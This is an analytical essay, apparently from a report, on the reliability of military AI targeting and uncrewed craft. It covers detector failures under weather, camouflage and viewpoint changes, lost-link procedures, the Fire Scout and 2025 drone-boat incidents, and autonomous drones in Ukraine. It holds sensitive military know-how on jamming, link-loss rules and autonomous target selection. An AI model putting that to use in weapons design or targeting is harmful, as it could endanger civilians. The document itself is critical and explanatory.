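In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well at first, when it had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the scene at a slant. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. It was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90%.

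The 90% was the program's own confidence, not a measured accuracy. If every identification scored about 0.9, a weapon with a threshold of 0.85 would have accepted all of them, even though three in four were wrong.

In Simpson's account, the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy. Defense One doesn't say how many images the testers used. Military Times later overstated the result by describing the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", when it came from an experiment with a second set of data. The test is still a useful warning, because the program gave its users no sign that anything was wrong.

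Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Defense One cites the work of Missy Cummings, an engineer and former Navy aviator, who likewise explained that a program becomes "brittle" when too many of its training images come from one vantage point. More varied images would probably have helped, but pictures of an enemy's missiles from every angle are hard to get.

### Failures that nobody tested for

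In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) argued that an autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its developers used. War makes such data hard to collect, so he expected failures that are certain to happen but impossible to anticipate individually.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a sales demonstration from October 2020. An executive of a military sensor company said that an algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones, while the video marked a tree and a person walking in a parking lot as identical targets. Soldiers can watch for this kind of error if tests reveal it. But the article also imagines an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of radiators for people. If no one had tested the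 sensor on radiators, soldiers would have no reason to doubt it until after the attack.

Many kinds of distribution shift are easy to foresee, since any army can expect its enemy to hide tanks under nets. It is harder to predict how far accuracy will fall, but developers can measure that if they have suitable images. Holland Michel therefore went too far in a statement published by UNIDIR (2021), which called autonomous systems "unique" because their failures are wide-ranging, inevitable and unforeseeable. The clock error at Dhahran had a simple arithmetic cause, yet it also surprised the people who depended on the Patriot.

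### Heat, fog and dirty lenses

Season and weather change how the same target looks in an image. Snow covers a vehicle's outline, and summer leaves hide parts of the vehicle. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), a paper on detecting drones with cameras, found that existing image collections often lack enough examples of different seasons and bad weather. A detector's developers may therefore be unable to tell that it works only in summer.

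Heat cameras avoid some problems with darkness but have their own. *ThermalDiffusion* (2025) notes that water appears cooler than the surrounding ground by day and warmer after sunset, because it loses heat more slowly. A network that learned from daytime images to treat warm patches as vehicles could therefore mistake a pond for a vehicle at night. The season, sensor calibration and viewing direction also affect the image, and a tank that has stood still for hours may no longer be recognizable because its engine has cooled.

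In a simple model of how fog reduces contrast, the camera receives a fraction e^(−*βd*) of the light from an object, where *d* is the distance to the object and *β* is the density of the fog. The fog fills in the rest with its own brightness. If *β* is 0.01 per metre, an object 100 metres away keeps 37% of its contrast with the background, and one 300 metres away keeps 5%.

Researchers can use this model to add fog to clear pictures. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) describes a test that adds ten different levels of fog to each clear video of a drone to show where detection begins to fail. *Multiple Distribution Shift -- Aerial (MDS-A)* (2025) offers simulated aerial images in six weather conditions for a similar purpose. With simulated fog, testers can change the fog and nothing else, but real fog also brings wet lenses and glare from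 headlights.

Dust, vibration or a cracked lens can blur the edges in a camera image that a detector depends on, and smoke can hide half a vehicle. A burnt-out tank without its turret may look nothing like the intact tanks in the training pictures, and wreckage may make a civilian truck look more like a military one.

Self-driving cars provide some evidence about false detections outside the laboratory. Cummings (2026) reports that in 50% of their crashes, another vehicle hits them from behind, compared with around 30% for human drivers. She thinks that many of these cars brake for obstacles that don't exist, possibly because of shadows or low sun, though the cause isn't known. The crash figures can't prove this, since a car that brakes more cautiously for real obstacles would also get hit from behind more often. A false detection makes a car stop, but it may make an autonomous weapon attack.

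### Correlations that mislead

A network learns whatever helps it match the labels on its training pictures, including patterns that have nothing to do with the object. If nearly all the pictures of tanks show muddy fields and nearly all the pictures of buses show paved streets, the network can get most labels right from the ground alone. It will pass a test that uses pictures from the same collection, but it may then mistake a bus on a farm track for a tank.

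Researchers call such patterns shortcuts. One remedy is to paste the same vehicle into many backgrounds, so that the background no longer predicts the label. But developers can only remove the correlations they think of. The angle of the sun, the make of the camera or the height of the photographer might also differ between the pictures of tanks and buses.

### Recent tests on vehicles and mines

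Studies of detectors usually report mean average precision (mAP), on a scale from 0 to 100. A detection counts as correct if it has the right label and its box overlaps enough with the true box. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 10 pixels square and one is 2 pixels to the side of the other, the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. Average precision summarizes the trade-off between missed objects and false detections across all confidence thresholds. mAP is the mean of average precision over the object categories, and often also over ten overlap requirements from 0.50 to 0.95.

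An mAP of 57 doesn't mean that 57% of identifications are correct. Slightly misplaced boxes can lower the score, though they may not matter for a weapon that aims at the middle of a vehicle. The score also treats confusing two types of enemy tank the same as confusing an enemy tank with a friendly one.

In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues, most of them at the Dutch research organization TNO, tested a detector on military vehicles with and without camouflage. They took a network already trained on large, general image collections and trained it further on 24 pictures of each of 15 types of uncamouflaged vehicle. They then tested it on seven of those types. Its mean average precision (mAP), a standard measure of detection accuracy, fell from 86.6 on 190 uncamouflaged pictures to 56.8 on 303 camouflaged ones.

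The score dropped by almost 30 points even though the camouflaged vehicles were mostly close to the camera and clearly visible. The detector had trouble telling similar types apart, since six of the seven share features such as a turret, a barrel and tracks. Branches and nets, which break up the outline, impaired recognition more than camouflage that mainly changes the surface. These results come from one detector and a small number of pictures taken near the ground, so they don't predict the error rate of any weapon.

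*RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), by another TNO team, tested how well a detector could find vehicles, without identifying their type, in thermal images from drones. The team trained the detector on three image collections, mostly taken from heights of 80 to 120 metres, and it scored 63.3 on new images from the same collections. It scored 50.8 on a fourth collection with a similar viewpoint and 25.6 on a fifth, taken by drones flying at 5 to 20 metres.

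In the last result, the vehicles had a size and shape unfamiliar to the detector, although a person would find them easier to recognize because they look larger from low altitude. When the team added real heat images from the low-altitude collection to the training data, the score rose to 52.3, so unfamiliarity explains most of the drop. The remaining gap suggests that vehicles were also inherently harder to detect in the low-altitude images.

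An image detector trained mainly on pictures taken from 100 metres up may become less reliable in the last seconds of a drone's dive at its target, because the view changes as the drone descends. Those seconds are also when an operator has the least time to intervene.

The table below gives the scores from the two TNO studies, before and after the researchers added artificial images to the training data.

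| Test images | mAP, real training images only | mAP, with artificial images added |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles, no camouflage | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| Military vehicles under nets | 60.4 | 74.8 |
| Military vehicles under foliage | 54.1 | 74.2 |
| Military vehicles, multi-spectral camouflage | 75.4 | 70.9 |
| Heat images, familiar collections | 63.3 | about 63 |
| Heat images, new collection, similar viewpoint | 50.8 | 60.1 |
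| Heat images, new collection, low altitude | 25.6 | 38.4 |

Accuracy also varies widely in other detection tasks. *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025) tested landmine detection from drones at different times of year and day. With an overlap requirement of 0.5, the average score was 50.8 on January afternoons and 29.3 at noon in May. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) found that one detector's overlap score ranged from 0.608 on one image collection to 0.001 on another, and reports a sharp fall on satellite images of tiny ships.

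### Scarce data and artificial pictures

Armed forces have fewer ways than carmakers to gather more training images, because much of what militaries want to recognize is rare, secret or in enemy hands. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026) describes military image collections as often small and sensitive, with little variety in public sources. *YOLOatr* (2025) attributes the lack of large collections of labelled military thermal images to confidentiality.

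Artificial pictures can fill some of the gap. Stein and colleagues used an image-editing model to add camouflage to their training pictures. This raised the overall score on real camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9. Even covering parts of the pictures with black bars raised it to 62.6, presumably because the detector learned to recognize vehicles from the parts left visible. Neither method reduced the score on uncamouflaged vehicles by more than the normal variation between runs.

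But poor artificial pictures can make a detector worse. The editing model could not depict multi-spectral camouflage accurately, and the score on real examples of it fell from 75.4 to 70.9. There were only 69 test pictures of this type, so the fall may be partly chance. The score rose to 79.8 after the researchers adjusted the editing model with 14 pairs of pictures based on real examples and used more of its output in training. The harm was clearer in work by Eker and colleagues. One of their models moved the vehicles when it turned ordinary pictures into heat images, so the boxes marking them no longer matched, and the detector performed worse than without the extra pictures.

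Developers also have to foresee a problem before they can create artificial data to address it. The TNO researchers could add nets and branches because they knew that armies use them. Nobody would add radiators to the training set for a weapon that attacks people unless they already suspected the problem.

### Noticing a shift, and enemies who cause one

A weapon could in principle check whether its images still resemble the training data and not attack if they don't. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) studies such monitoring for systems with limited computing power, such as a search-and-rescue drone, and measures how long the detection takes. If a monitor needs a hundred images to detect fog, it will be too late for a drone that attacks after ten. Designers must also set another threshold, for how much the images can differ from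 the training data before the weapon holds fire, because a weapon that held fire at every cloud would be useless.

Someone also has to decide what happens after an alarm. A connected operator could look at the image, but a drone that has lost its link has to follow a rule set beforehand. Breaking off the attack is the safest choice for bystanders, though commanders may resist it if it means losing the drone or letting a real target escape.

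An enemy can cause a shift deliberately, by changing how objects look or by feeding false data to a sensor. Researchers have made a car misread a speed limit and a recognition program label an apple as a music player, according to Popular Science. Average accuracy is a poor guide to how a detector will perform against an enemy, who will look for the cases in which it does worst. The deception doesn't need to fool people, and most of the camouflaged vehicles in the TNO pictures were plainly visible to them. An enemy could also try to make a civilian object resemble a target, so that the weapon wastes its warhead and kills civilians.

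### People misidentify targets too

Supporters of automation can reply that human judgement has a poor record. Lawfare lists a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians, seven of them children, whom the military had misidentified. In March 2026, an apparent US strike on an Iranian elementary school killed at least 175 people.

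The reply is serious, but these cases don't show that image recognition would have done better. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, links the school strike to ageing databases and reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. A camera that recognized the building perfectly would not have helped if the target list was wrong. Some targeting experts hope that an automatic check against public maps could flag such mistakes for a person to review, which would use AI to check targets rather than choose them.

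There is some evidence that software can help people identify targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in October 2021 that, in a simulated battle, AI had cut a process that took up to five hours to one hour and improved accuracy. But this tested people working with software, so we can't infer from it how the software would have done alone.

A fair comparison would test soldiers and software on the same scenes, including bad weather and unfamiliar places, and count both missed targets and false alarms. Suppose each examines 100 tanks and 1,000 civilian vehicles. The software finds 90 tanks and wrongly flags 10 civilian vehicles, while the soldiers find 70 tanks and wrongly flag five. The software isn't necessarily worse at telling them apart, because it also found more tanks. Testers would need to raise the software's threshold for flagging a vehicle until it also found only 70 tanks,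 and then compare the false alarms. They would also need to use a realistic share of civilian vehicles, since false alarms can outnumber correct identifications where real targets are rare.

People in the comparison should have the sources of information they would have in the field, such as a radio to ask another unit, and only as much time as a real attack allows. Soldiers working with the software should form a separate group, because supervising a machine is a different task from identifying targets unaided. The comparison should also record whether the same errors occur together. If a hundred drones run the same software, they can all misidentify the same unusual bus, while a hundred soldiers are less likely to all make that mistake.

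Public lists of mistaken strikes can't replace such a test. They leave out correct decisions, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them, and investigators may never identify some errors.

A machine's strongest advantage may be its ability to wait. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes the analyst Larry Lewis's suggestion that an uncrewed system could use "tactical patience" and move closer before attacking, since no one would die if it were lost. This is a good argument against firing early in self-defence. But TNO's low-altitude results suggest that a closer view helps only if the detector was trained on close views or a person is watching the picture.

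### The dispute over generative models

The detectors described so far choose from a fixed list of labels. Generative models, such as Anthropic's Claude, produce text or images, and many can answer open-ended questions about a picture. Such a model might use context that a simple detector ignores, such as by recognizing a school bus from the children beside it. It might also hallucinate, or produce a plausible but false answer.

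In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, use its models in fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons, and that using them this way would put American troops and civilians at risk (Amodei, 2026). He added that without proper oversight these weapons can't exercise the judgement of trained soldiers, and that the necessary safeguards don't exist yet.

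Amodei called the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital and said that fully autonomous ones might prove critical for national defence. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. By his account, the department threatened to stop using Anthropic's models, label the company a supply-chain risk and use emergency production powers to force it to remove its restrictions.

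The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models "for any lawful purpose", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, accused Amodei of wanting to control the military personally. The Decoder's *Anthropic still won't give the Pentagon unrestricted access to its AI models* (2026) reported that a senior official had said negotiating individual uses with Anthropic wasn't practical and that OpenAI, Google and xAI were more willing to work with the Pentagon.

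The official's complaint is understandable, since a commander needs to know in advance what the software may do. But it concerns who sets the limits and doesn't address Amodei's claim about reliability. Amodei published no error rates in his statement, so outsiders can't tell how far the models fall short or what standard he would accept. His claim also covers only the most advanced general-purpose models and has little bearing on a small detector trained to find one type of vehicle.

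In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an Air Force official named Cropsey favours narrow uses of AI, because experienced people can then still tell roughly what the result should look like and catch a bad answer. Reviewing is harder when the task is so complex that nobody can connect the inputs to the output. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports that targeting tools still hallucinated in trials, so such reviews remain necessary. A fully autonomous weapon would lack this safeguard, because it would attack without anyone checking its answer first.

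## Uncrewed craft that lost contact or ignored commands

An operator can call off a distant weapon's mistaken attack only if a stop command reaches the weapon and the weapon obeys it. In August 2010 an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed US Navy helicopter, lost contact with its operators and flew towards Washington instead of returning to base. During the Navy's 2025 drone boat trials, boats stalled, collided and rejected commands. None of these craft attacked anyone, but the incidents bear on whether an operator can rely on a remote stop command.

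### How a craft detects a lost link

A craft can detect a lost link only from the absence of messages, and a one-second gap may just mean that a wing has come between its aerial and the operator's. To deal with this, the control station commonly sends a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals. The craft restarts a timer whenever a heartbeat arrives. If the timer reaches a set limit, the software treats the link as lost and begins a preset procedure.

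Suppose the station sends one heartbeat a second and interference destroys one in five at random. A craft that declares a lost link after five missed heartbeats in a row will do so wrongly about once an hour. If the limit is ten, it will do so about once in 3,400 hours. Real interference comes in bursts, so false alarms would be more common.

A longer time limit for declaring the link lost has a drawback, because the craft keeps following its last instruction while it waits. With a ten-second limit, a drone flying at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres before its software declares the link lost. If it is diving at a target 200 metres away when the link fails, it will hit the target before the preset procedure starts.

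A link can also fail in only one direction. An operator may still receive video of an attack after the drone has stopped receiving commands. If the video fails instead, the drone still receives heartbeats, the regular signals it uses to check the link, so it continues normally while its operator sees nothing.

### What the craft does next

Most uncrewed aircraft switch to a preplanned flight path when they lose contact, according to Christian Fighter Pilot, a personal blog on military aviation. Each of the usual paths can turn out badly.

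Returning to base makes sense on a test flight, since people there expect the aircraft and can recover it. But a jammer that blocks the radio link may also block satellite navigation, so the drone may be unable to find its way back. If it took off from a ship, the ship may have moved. An enemy can also follow the drone home and find its operator.

Circling gives a drone that has lost contact time to recover the link, which works well if a hill blocked the signal. If a jammer below blocked it, the drone may circle inside the jammed area until it runs out of fuel. Landing at once keeps the drone from straying, but it may come down on a motorway or an enemy position.

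A boat can shut down its engine, but it will then drift, and other vessels may run into it or an enemy may tow it away. Continuing the mission is often reasonable for a boat mapping the seabed, because it can finish its route and deliver the data later.

Designers can combine these procedures, for example by programming a drone to return if it is over friendly territory and ditch if it is over the sea. Each extra rule gives testers more combinations to check, and these rules depend on the drone's position reading being correct.

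### Continuing an attack without a link

If a drone loses its link and then returns, circles, lands or shuts down, the attack ends. The drone may still crash or cause a collision, but only by accident. If it continues, the strike is based on what the operator knew before the link failed. Suppose an operator selects a parked military truck and the link fails one minute before impact. If a family stops beside the truck in that minute, the operator can't cancel the strike, even if another camera shows the family clearly.

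There is a strong military case for letting a drone continue its attack after it loses contact. If every drone turns back when it loses contact, an enemy can protect a headquarters with a jammer. The risk also depends on the target, since a truck may drive away within ten minutes while a dock will still be there, although people may have arrived at it. Some drones in Ukraine have no link at all, so nobody can call them off after launch. The US directive on autonomous weapons requires that a weapon be designed to end an engagement or seek an operator's input if it can't stay within its commander's limits.

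Designers also have to decide what a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator. If it attacks unless it receives a stop command, an enemy who jams that command lets the attack go ahead. Designers could instead require a continuous permission signal and make the weapon break off when the signal ends, so that jamming would cancel the attack. This is safer for bystanders, but commanders have reason to resist it because it gives the enemy an easy defence.

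### The Fire Scout over Maryland, 2010

The Fire Scout was flying from Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland on 2 August 2010. CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* reports that it was supposed to follow a preprogrammed route over Webster Field, an annex of the station. The operators lost contact with it about 75 minutes after take-off, according to FlightGlobal.

A Navy spokesman, quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*, said that a program should then have made the helicopter "immediately return to the airfield to land safely". Flying's *Unmanned Navy Copter Goes Rogue in D.C. Airspace* reports that it instead flew about 23 miles north-northwest at 2,000 feet and entered the restricted airspace around the capital. It was still about 40 miles from Washington. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington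 DC* (2010) says the Navy had programmed it to circle. The spokesman is a better source, but on either account the helicopter didn't do what it should have done.

The operators switched to another ground control station, regained control and landed the helicopter at Webster Field. Regaining control took about 30 minutes, according to IEEE Spectrum, and the military nearly sent fighters to intercept the helicopter. If the helicopter covered the 23 miles in that time, its average speed was 46 miles per hour. A drone flying at 200 miles per hour would have travelled 100 miles in the same 30 minutes.

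The Navy blamed a "software anomaly" for the helicopter's failure to follow its procedure. IEEE Spectrum and Engadget also blame software for the loss of contact, while The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) blames a software error combined with "an unfortunate user action". A second station restored control, so the helicopter's receiver was probably working, and at least part of the trouble may have been in the first station or in how its crew used it.

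As with the two Patriot batteries that both reported a false missile in 2003, it matters whether the lost link and the failed return program had the same cause. If one software fault can disable both, the return program is a much weaker safeguard than its own test record suggests.

The Navy grounded its Fire Scouts and, according to Flying, found and corrected the fault. Military Periscope's *Fire Scout UAVs Ready To Return To Flight* (2010) reports that flights were to resume on 20 September at Yuma, Arizona, instead of Webster Field. The move was sensible because the helicopters would be far from Washington if the corrected software failed again.

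Fighter aircraft can stop a stray drone without relying on its software. According to Engadget, the Air Force had to bring down an MQ-9 Reaper drone in Afghanistan in September 2009. But this works only if an armed aircraft can reach the drone in time, and it would be a poor defence against dozens of small drones malfunctioning at once.

### Boats that rejected their commands

In May 2025 the US Navy tried to launch 30 drone boats that relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the American company Anduril. The boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, which made them a hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Military personnel worked through the night to tow them to shore, finishing at 9 a.m. The Wall Street Journal described the trial that November, in an article quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*.

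The quoted passage suggests that all 30 boats idled, but *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, The Daily Upside's summary of the same article, says more than a dozen did. Even the lower number is evidence of a common cause. If each of 30 boats had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of 13 or more failing in the same trial would be about two in a million.

Idling is a fairly safe response to a command that the software can't accept, and much safer than continuing at speed. But in a follow-up report, four of the sailors involved complained of safety violations and said the company had misguided the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected and checked the software configuration immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

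Anduril replied that the press had taken a few failures out of context. According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company said that a software fault had disabled several boats and that engineers fixed it before testing resumed. Anduril argued that large exercises are the right place to discover such problems because they combine systems built on different assumptions. It also said the reported failures were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests.

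The argument about exercises is reasonable, since it is better to find a fault in a trial than in a war. The total number of tests is less informative, because outsiders can't judge the boats' reliability without knowing how many of those tests involved sending commands to a group of boats, and how often the boats carried them out. Anduril's reply also doesn't settle the sailors' complaint about the guidance the company gave them.

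### A capsized support boat and a collision

Two more accidents followed that summer, in tests that Reuters described in August 2025. In one, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel made by BlackSea Technologies when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention.

Some weeks later, in July, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials tried to fix a software problem, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, passed over its deck and landed back in the water. Two rival companies, BlackSea and Saronic, had each built one of the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage in which the moving boat approaches at high speed and hits a wave just before the collision.

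Reuters attributes both accidents to a combination of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside companies. Its only source for this is an unnamed person with direct knowledge. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Reuters doesn't say what the human errors were.

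"Communication" here means messages between programs, not the radio link to the operator. One company's system may control the engine while another company's software decides where the boat should go. Suppose the autonomy software is designed to stop the boat by sending no further instructions, but the engine controller is designed to keep the last throttle setting until it receives a new one. Each program follows its own specification, but the boat keeps moving. If the operator's stop command has to pass through the autonomy software, it can reach the boat without reaching the engine. There is no public evidence that this mismatch caused either accident.

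Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that acquired technology for the tests, afterwards paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris. The company, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels, said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The pause suggests that officials had concerns but doesn't establish that L3Harris's software caused the accidents. A Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach".

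The captain of the support boat was a tow rope's length from the vessel that capsized his boat. Being that close didn't protect him, though Reuters doesn't report whether anyone tried to stop the vessel remotely. In the July collision, a boat moving at 30 knots would have covered about 150 metres in ten seconds. To prevent the collision, someone would have had to notice that it was heading for the stalled boat and send a command while it still had room to slow down or turn.

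The collision also shows a weakness of using "stop" as the safe response. A stationary boat endangers others that keep moving, so an operator who controls a group may need to stop or redirect all of them.

### Trials and combat in 2026

Saronic's Corsair boats were used in war a year later. In June 2026, one helped recover two US service members after an Army helicopter went down near the Strait of Hormuz, according to Military Times' *CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (2026). On 12 July, three Corsairs struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. New Atlas' *US makes historic drone boat strike in Iran* (2026) says they approached from different directions "under autonomous control" and detonated at a dock.

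The strike shows that the boats could reach a fixed target together. Neither account describes an attempt to call them off, so the strike isn't evidence that an operator could have done so. Attacking a known dock is also easier than telling a military boat from a fishing boat. Joshua Tallis, an analyst at the Center for Naval Analyses, told Military Times that the public examples from the war were "an iterative learning moment, not a fully formed vision of the future fight".

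In September, a US underwater drone malfunctioned while surveying the region's waters and Iran captured it. US Central Command said it was an older model without sensitive data or classified sensors, according to The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). A craft that shuts down in contested waters can be captured, so a navy that fears losing its equipment has a reason to prefer craft that keep going after a fault. Tallis cited estimates that a Corsair costs about $1.1 million, so even uncrewed boats aren't cheap to abandon.

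Peaceful voyages give a better picture of long-distance operation. In 2025 engineers at NIWC Atlantic, a Navy technology centre, sent an uncrewed boat called Lightfish across the Atlantic to prove they could command and control it throughout. Defense Daily's *Leidos MUSVs Successfully Operated With Navy At RIMPAC, Carrier Strike Group* (2026) reports, citing the ship's maker, Leidos, that the uncrewed Sea Hunter operated autonomously for more than 2,000 nautical miles at RIMPAC 2026, a large international exercise. Anduril said in Seapower (2026) that it was testing its autonomy software at sea every day on a substitute vessel.

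These projects suggest that the problems of 2025 don't affect every uncrewed vessel, and that distance alone doesn't necessarily break a link. But a long voyage may require only occasional course changes, whereas an operator who wants to cancel an attack needs one particular command to work within seconds, possibly while an enemy is jamming the link.

The Navy is also preparing for craft that act without waiting for instructions. Its *Fighting Instructions* of February 2026 set out roles for uncrewed craft, and Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, said that "Delegated Autonomy Levels" would define what a crewed or uncrewed unit may do on its own. These levels could help a commander understand how a craft that has lost contact will behave, if its software follows them.

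### How far an operator can rely on a stop command

For a stop command to work, the operator has to notice the error and send the command, the radio has to deliver it, the software has to accept it, and the engine or warhead has to respond. If each of these five steps works 99 times in 100 and failures are independent, all five work about 95 times in 100. They also have to finish before the weapon hits its target.

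The steps are unlikely to be independent. Operators need the stop command most when something has already gone wrong, and the same fault may block it. A program that has frozen while steering towards the wrong ship may also have stopped reading its messages. Even if a healthy boat obeyed 1,000 stop commands in testing, testers would not know whether a faulty one would stop. They would learn more by freezing the autonomy software, or feeding it a false position, and then sending the command.

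Designers can reduce the problem with a separate receiver that cuts a boat's engine or disarms a warhead without relying on the main software. On a drone in flight, disarming the warhead is usually safer than cutting the engine, which would make the drone fall on whatever is below. The receiver would not work if a jammer blocked its signal, and an enemy who learned its code could disarm every weapon of that type.

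## Drones in Ukraine that chose targets without a radio link, 2024 to 2026

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone without a radio link flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit an apartment building and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators concluded that its software was choosing the exact target. A Ukrainian manufacturer says that ten drones found and killed Russian soldiers without human help in a test near Bakhmut about two years earlier. Investigators have physical evidence from Zaporizhzhia, but the only public evidence for the Bakhmut test is the manufacturer's statement.

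### How jamming led to drones without a link

Jamming by both armies is so intense near the front line that it stops many remotely piloted drones short of their targets, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. A jammer drowns out the operator's signal at the drone's receiver, most easily near the target, because a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of distance. If the operator and the jammer transmit with equal power, the jamming is 100 times stronger than the operator's signal when the drone is 10 kilometres from the operator and 1 kilometre from the jammer. At 200 metres from the jammer, it is about 2,500 times stronger.

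A link can fail even without jamming. In Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukrainian AI-powered drones are already selecting their own targets*, the flight instructor Roman Svitan also blames the radio horizon, the distance beyond which the curve of the earth blocks the signal. Over flat ground, that distance in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the sum of the square roots of the two aerials' heights in metres. If the operator's aerial is on a 10-metre mast, a drone stays in contact out to about 54 kilometres when flying at 100 metres, but only to about 31 kilometres at 20 metres. A drone descending on a target 40 kilometres away would therefore lose its link unless another aircraft relayed the signal.

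Russia was the first to use large numbers of fibre-optic drones, which trail a cable that jammers can't affect. It also adopted mesh networks, in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. Both methods keep the operator connected to the drone, so autonomous targeting wasn't the only way around jamming. But a cable limits how far a drone can fly, and an enemy can still jam the relayed signals.

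Ukraine put more effort into onboard software, especially last-mile guidance. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* describes drones that lock on to a target and fly the last few hundred metres by themselves. The Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law sells a module for this from $150. The firm says the module multiplies hit rates by two to five and adds 10% to 20% to the price of a drone. Even if the hit rate doubles and the price rises by 20%, each hit costs 40% less.

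Last-mile guidance works only if the link lasts until the operator has found a target. If jamming cuts the link 3 kilometres from the target and the camera can't show a truck clearly from more than 1 kilometre away, the operator can't choose a target. The army can then send the drone to fixed coordinates, which is no use against a moving truck, or let the software search. A drone that needs no link also can't give away its launch crew's position through its transmissions.

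Jamming also affects satellite navigation, so such a drone needs another way to find its route. It can find the stored picture of the ground that best matches its camera view and correct its course. The Molfar Intelligence Institute (2026), a Ukrainian research group, notes that American Tomahawk cruise missiles used a version of this method in the 1980s. A computer costing a few hundred dollars can now navigate this way and also recognize targets.

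Russia probably used such a drone in combat before the Zaporizhzhia strike. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, writes that Ukrainian specialists examined captured V2U drones and found no communication parts that would let an operator control them, but enough computing power to run recognition software. The drones flew in groups and apparently recognized one another by painted markings. She thinks the V2U was likely fully autonomous, and says that Russia kept developing its use despite civilian casualties.

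International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* lists an Intel wireless adapter among the V2U's parts, but the adapter is unlikely to have connected the drone to a distant operator. Ordinary adapters of this type have a short range, so technicians may have used it to load data before take-off.

### Kargu-2 drones in Libya

Claims of this kind go back to the Libyan civil war. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 quadcopters might have attacked people autonomously there the year before, but this remains unproven. Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026) notes that the panel gave no specifics, and Glavcom (2026), a Ukrainian news site, adds that nobody confirmed any deaths. A drone that can attack by itself may also have a manual mode, so its presence on a battlefield doesn't show whether the drone or an operator chose the target.

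### The test near Bakhmut

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who supplied the technology, described the Ukrainian test of ten drones to New Scientist at an embassy press event, and the magazine published his account in June 2026. According to Lrytas, the quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for targets and steered the drones into them. The operators had no video and no way to intervene. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026).

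The unit afterwards sent piloted drones to inspect the area. They found what he called "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

Kokhanovskyy says he wasn't at the test, and he didn't name the unit that was. Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer questions about it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) considers official confirmation unlikely, since Ukraine says it doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without a person. The date is also uncertain. Small Wars Journal puts the test in mid-2024, but Lrytas and Glavcom place it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, and Ukraine's large counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023.

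Even if the account is accurate, the piloted drones showed only the aftermath, and no recording shows the attacks. A shell or another unit's drone could have killed the soldiers, since this was one of the most heavily contested parts of the front. If one drone hit each victim and one hit the truck, about seven of the ten drones are unaccounted for. They may have crashed, found no target or hit something that nobody noticed.

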